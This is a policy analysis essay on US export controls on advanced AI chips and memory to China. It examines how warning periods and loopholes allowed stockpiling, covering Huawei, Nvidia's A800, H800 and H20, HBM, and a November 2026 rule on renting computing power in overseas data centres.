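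Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts in May 2025 that the company had a strong stockpile of chips from earlier purchases and could train several more generations of its models. The H20 restriction did not last long. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues noted that the US government had indicated it would grant Nvidia a licence.

An expected ban and ordinary demand explain the timing of the orders equally well. After DeepSeek released its widely publicised R1 model in January 2025, more Chinese companies wanted to run such models for their customers. The H20 suits that work because it has more memory than the H100.

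### Allen's argument about delay

In December 2024, Allen argued that stockpiling had repeatedly been China's first response to export controls. He gave Huawei's purchases before the 2020 rules as the earliest example and HBM and chipmaking equipment as the latest. He thought the new controls would be much less effective because they took effect so long after US intentions became clear. The United States and its allies had updated their controls about once a year, while Chinese companies could place large, expensive orders at short notice. Allen accepted that delay spares American sellers some losses, but thought it made China's path to self-sufficiency easier.

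| Case | First public sign | Rule published | Shipments had to stop | Quantity | Period that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own chips from TSMC | November 2019 | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | Over two million Tiangang chips, by one anonymous account | Loophole, including the warning period |
| A800 and H800 | June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | Hundreds of thousands | Loophole of about a year |
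| HBM | Late July 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 13 million stacks in all | Warning and grace |
| ASML's advanced lithography machines | October 2022 | June 2023 | End of 2023, under Dutch licences | Enough for 85,000 wafers a month at SMIC | Gap between US and Dutch rules |
| H20 | January 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion delivered in the final quarter | Warning |

HBM fits Allen's argument best. On SemiAnalysis's figures, BIS could have stopped shipments of up to 7 million stacks if it had applied the rule on the day it was published. At about eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. The 7 million figure is an upper limit because Samsung may have shipped some of the HBM before the rule was published, and would presumably have rushed out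 more if it had expected an immediate ban.

The A800 and H800 fit the pattern less well. Delay weakened that control, but the cause was a badly drawn threshold. Keeping the October 2023 fix completely secret would have changed little, because most of the sales would already have taken place. The Dutch lithography controls were late because two governments had to agree, and BIS could not have prevented that delay just by writing its own rules faster.

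### Stockpiling and ordinary demand

Allen also assumes that Chinese companies bought these goods because they expected controls, but many would have bought large amounts anyway. TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, attributed the strong demand for HBM in 2024 to the global AI boom, which had made Chinese companies eager to build their own AI chips. The A800 and H800 went on sale just as ChatGPT was setting off that boom.

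Sales totals cannot separate the two motives, but other evidence sometimes can. SiEn and Pensun left machines unused, which a company buying for current production would have little reason to do. The 13 million HBM stacks were enough for more than three times the 507,000 Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024, which suggests stockpiling. Other Chinese chip designers also needed HBM, and Huawei planned to grow, but ordinary growth would not explain a rush of deliveries just before a legal deadline. There is no comparable evidence for the A800 and H800. Lau's statement is some evidence for the H20, but it does not show how many of Tencent's chips were H20s.

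Most Nvidia chips probably went into data centres soon after they arrived, which left the buyers without a reserve like Huawei's stock of Kirin processors. But a data centre can use its AI chips for years, whereas Huawei used up a Kirin processor with each phone it sold.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, more than a year after BIS banned further H800 sales, and reported that the final training run took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H800s. Running together, 10,000 H800s could complete such a run in about 12 days and then be used to train the next model. The number of chips buyers received before the ban therefore matters more for a control on AI chips than whether they were stockpiling.

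HBM is different because Huawei uses it up when it builds chips, so a ban eventually limits production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 with the memory China could produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, though half of them will have slower memory. Stockpiled HBM delayed the shortage by a year or more but did not prevent it.

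## The November 2026 rule on remote access and the case for shorter notice

By 12 November 2026, Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia computing capacity in data centres outside China, because they feared that Washington would soon stop them from renting it. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, some companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller AI labs were considering doing the same. It mentions no signed contracts. BIS released its rule three or four days later.

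The companies wanted to rent chips because they could not lawfully buy them. BIS had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. From November 2023 it also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It confirmed this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore use chips in Malaysia that sellers could not lawfully ship to Shanghai. This loophole lasted more than four years, compared with one year for the gap in Huawei's 2019 listing.

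The warning period was also long, though it has no clear starting date. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access when Michelle Nie published "Closing the Remote Access Loop" in July 2026. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* then reported that officials were close to finishing the rule. In November, a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, alarmed Chinese companies.

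### The terms of the rule

The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. Law firms date the rule to 16 November, when BIS filed the text for public inspection. The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The 10,000 H800s that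 SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent company would be about thirteen times the threshold.

BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be enough to serve a model to customers, but training a large model on them would be awkward because chips have to exchange data constantly during training. BIS also exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

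The second main requirement is a licence for any export of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

| | Rule of May 2020 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from release to effect | None | Three or four days |
| Goods that could still be delivered | Huawei-designed chips already in production | Shipments already on their way |
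| Time allowed for those deliveries | 120 days by BIS's count | 30 days |
| Existing services | Not covered | 90 days to obtain a licence |

The 2026 terms for goods are much stricter than those of 2020. TSMC could still finish wafers in 2020, but a server that was complete and still in the factory on 19 November 2026 did not qualify. The 90 days for existing data centres are more generous. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS tells operators already serving Chinese companies to obtain a licence within that time or "face future export restrictions".

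Ten thousand chips running continuously for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours, enough to repeat DeepSeek's final V3 training run seven times. A Chinese lab that already had a large cluster abroad in November could therefore do a lot of training before the deadline of 17 February 2027.

### Why a reservation is not a stockpile

Huawei could stockpile Kirin processors and build phones with them two years later, but nobody can store computing time. If a rented chip sits idle for an hour, that hour is lost, and a reservation is only an operator's promise to provide hours later. The chips stay in the operator's building, under the laws of the country where the building is.

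The US government can therefore end a lab's access to rented chips, which it could never do with chips stockpiled in a Shenzhen warehouse. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published four days before the rule took legal form, lists the power to end access "almost instantly" among the benefits of letting Chinese labs rent. But a lab can keep what it computes, so if it trains a model on rented chips before the deadline, it still has the model afterwards.

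A reservation made in the second week of November was probably worth little a week later. BIS gave the 90 days to data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before publication, so a reservation for capacity not yet in use would not qualify. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold. The reservation keeps some value because BIS promises to review applications case by case, whereas in 2019 it presumed it would refuse licences for Huawei.

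Operators may also end such contracts voluntarily. DayOne Data Centers, a large operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, after the United States put it on a trade blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A blacklisting is more severe than a licence requirement, but either gives an operator that depends on Nvidia for its next servers reason to be cautious.

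### Early effects

Warning of the 2020 rule increased Huawei's supply, because TSMC was willing to fill large orders while it could. In Malaysia, warning of the 2026 rule seems to have reduced supply. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that two or three days before BIS released the rule, banking executives were already saying that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in the country. A chipmaker is paid on delivery, but a data centre takes years to repay its loans, so lending is risky when the tenant may soon lose access.

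*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest account of what followed. It cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they cannot fill even existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are said to be trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and lenders have paused loans to such projects. These reports are second-hand and cover barely two weeks. The article's figure of about $11 billion comes from public trade statistics for 2026 and probably describes chips that passed through the region, so it does not measure business lost to the rule.

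Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This seems to remain possible under the new BIS requirement, which covers exports and overseas data centres, because chips that stay in the country are not exported.

### Chips held up by Beijing

Huawei needed only a willing seller and enough time to stockpile chips in 2020, but Chinese buyers in 2026 also need their own government's permission to import them. Reuters reported on 6 November that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong waiting for shipment to the mainland (republished by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

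The United States had barred the H200 from China until the Trump administration decided in 2025 to allow sales to approved customers. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. By May 2026 US officials had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then held the chips back to avoid depending more on American technology. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. The Information reported in July that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, a third of the number now in Hong Kong.

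US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an American export ban would come too late to stop the 600,000 chips. They are a kind of reserve, and a large one even compared with the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, but Beijing decides when anyone may use them. Chinese companies clearly want the chips. One of Reuters's sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

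Reuters had also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US controls. At list price they would cost over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. The buyers may expect the United States to restrict this card too, as it did the H20, or they may need whatever they can get while the H200 is held up. Orders may also far exceed deliveries, as with the H20 in early 2025.

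### Ways to shorten notice

The simplest way to shorten notice is to make a rule binding on the day it becomes public. BIS came close to this when it listed Huawei in 2019. The cost falls on suppliers who have broken no rule. When the H20 restriction took effect without a grace period in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The loss depends heavily on the product. Nvidia can sell an H200 to someone else, but TSMC could not have found another buyer for a half-finished wafer of Huawei's processors. Immediate rules therefore cost suppliers least when they cover standard chips that are in demand elsewhere.

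BIS could instead set a cut-off date, possibly before the rule's publication, and let suppliers deliver only what customers had ordered by then. If BIS had allowed Samsung to deliver only the high-bandwidth memory ordered before the first press reports of July 2024, the later rush would have gained buyers nothing. But officials would have to trust the dates on contracts between foreign companies, and both parties would gain from backdating them. The 2020 test was whether a factory had started production, which is harder to fake because a chip plant logs every wafer. Suppliers would also object to losing sales that were legal when they agreed to them.

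The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify a single company that a named product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October, with licence requirements due to apply from 17 November. But on 23 October, according to an Nvidia securities filing, the government told the company that the requirement was effective immediately for its most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800. That removed 25 days in which Nvidia could have shipped them. Nvidia also learned of the April 2025 H20 restriction by direct notice, with no published rule beforehand.

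Such letters bind only the companies that receive them, so a rival with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets its own letter. They therefore work well when one company makes nearly all of the product. They would have been less useful for chipmaking equipment, which many companies in several countries sell. The October 2023 letter also came too late to affect most sales of the A800 and H800.

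The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a government team that would forecast which chips will matter, so that officials could act sooner. Engineers on such a team might have warned officials in 2022 how quickly Nvidia could adapt the A100 to their thresholds. The team would do less about leaks, and its forecasts could be wrong. If it overestimated a chip, American companies would lose sales for no benefit. The industry might also learn from the team's requests for information what controls were coming.

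### What haste and secrecy cost

Officials who want to surprise buyers cannot consult widely, which makes mistakes more likely. BIS found the gap for ready-made chips in its May 2020 rule only once the public could comment. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the 2026 rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but can be amended after a 60-day comment period. That is a reasonable compromise, though any gap stays open until officials amend the rule.

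A long notice period can be worse for a control than a drafting error. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, gave exporters 120 days to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), with the period due to end in mid-May. During that time, industry and allied governments protested and a new administration took office. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

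Getting allies' consent also takes time, and each government consulted is another possible source of leaks. In November 2026 the United States acted first and threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Within a week Malaysia also advised operators not to host or serve seven blacklisted companies (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

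*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk. Malaysia complied quickly because its data centres need American chips. The Netherlands had a stronger position over lithography because ASML makes machines that American companies do not.

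A policy of surprise would also change how buyers behave between rules. If a ban can come on any day, a sensible company always keeps a reserve, as Huawei did in 2019. Shorter notice would therefore replace some last-minute buying with steady stockpiling. Companies would probably still stockpile less in total, because holding stock all the time is expensive, as Huawei's write-downs showed, and AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Nobody has measured this change in behavior, which would be largest among rich companies such as ByteDance and Tencent.

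International agreements to limit AI would face the same problem, because negotiations are public and slow. One answer is to regulate chips that companies already own as well as new sales. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a treaty that would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and have governments move such clusters into monitored sites. Buying chips before the start date would then bring no legal advantage, though it would still help a buyer who could hide them.

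### The dispute over self-sufficiency

Some critics think export controls are misdirected, however much notice is given. Nvidia and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by giving Chinese chipmakers customers that American companies would otherwise have served. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that if the company does not sell to China, the United States gives up the world's second-largest market. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds Huang's case inconsistent. By his summary, Huang holds both that Nvidia's sales would not affect how much computing power China has and that they would decide whether Chinese developers stay with Nvidia's software.

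SemiAnalysis accepts a weaker version of the argument. In its November article, it suggests that access to rented Nvidia chips makes China slightly less motivated to use Chinese ones. If so, the new rule will send some business to Huawei, provided Huawei can make enough chips.

Allen answers that delayed controls give China just as much reason to replace American products, and also let it stockpile the foreign supplies that make replacement easier. This is convincing for memory and chipmaking machines, which Huawei and SMIC have used to make Chinese chips, but less convincing for finished AI chips. A Chinese company with a large stockpile of H20s has less need to buy from Huawei, so stockpiling finished chips may slow the growth of domestic chipmakers.

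The H200s in Hong Kong count against Nvidia's side of the dispute. The United States allowed the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing held most of them back and told companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. ITIF and Nvidia could reply that years of American controls made Beijing this cautious, and the 2020 cut-off of Huawei surely contributed. Even so, lifting a control no longer restores the earlier market.
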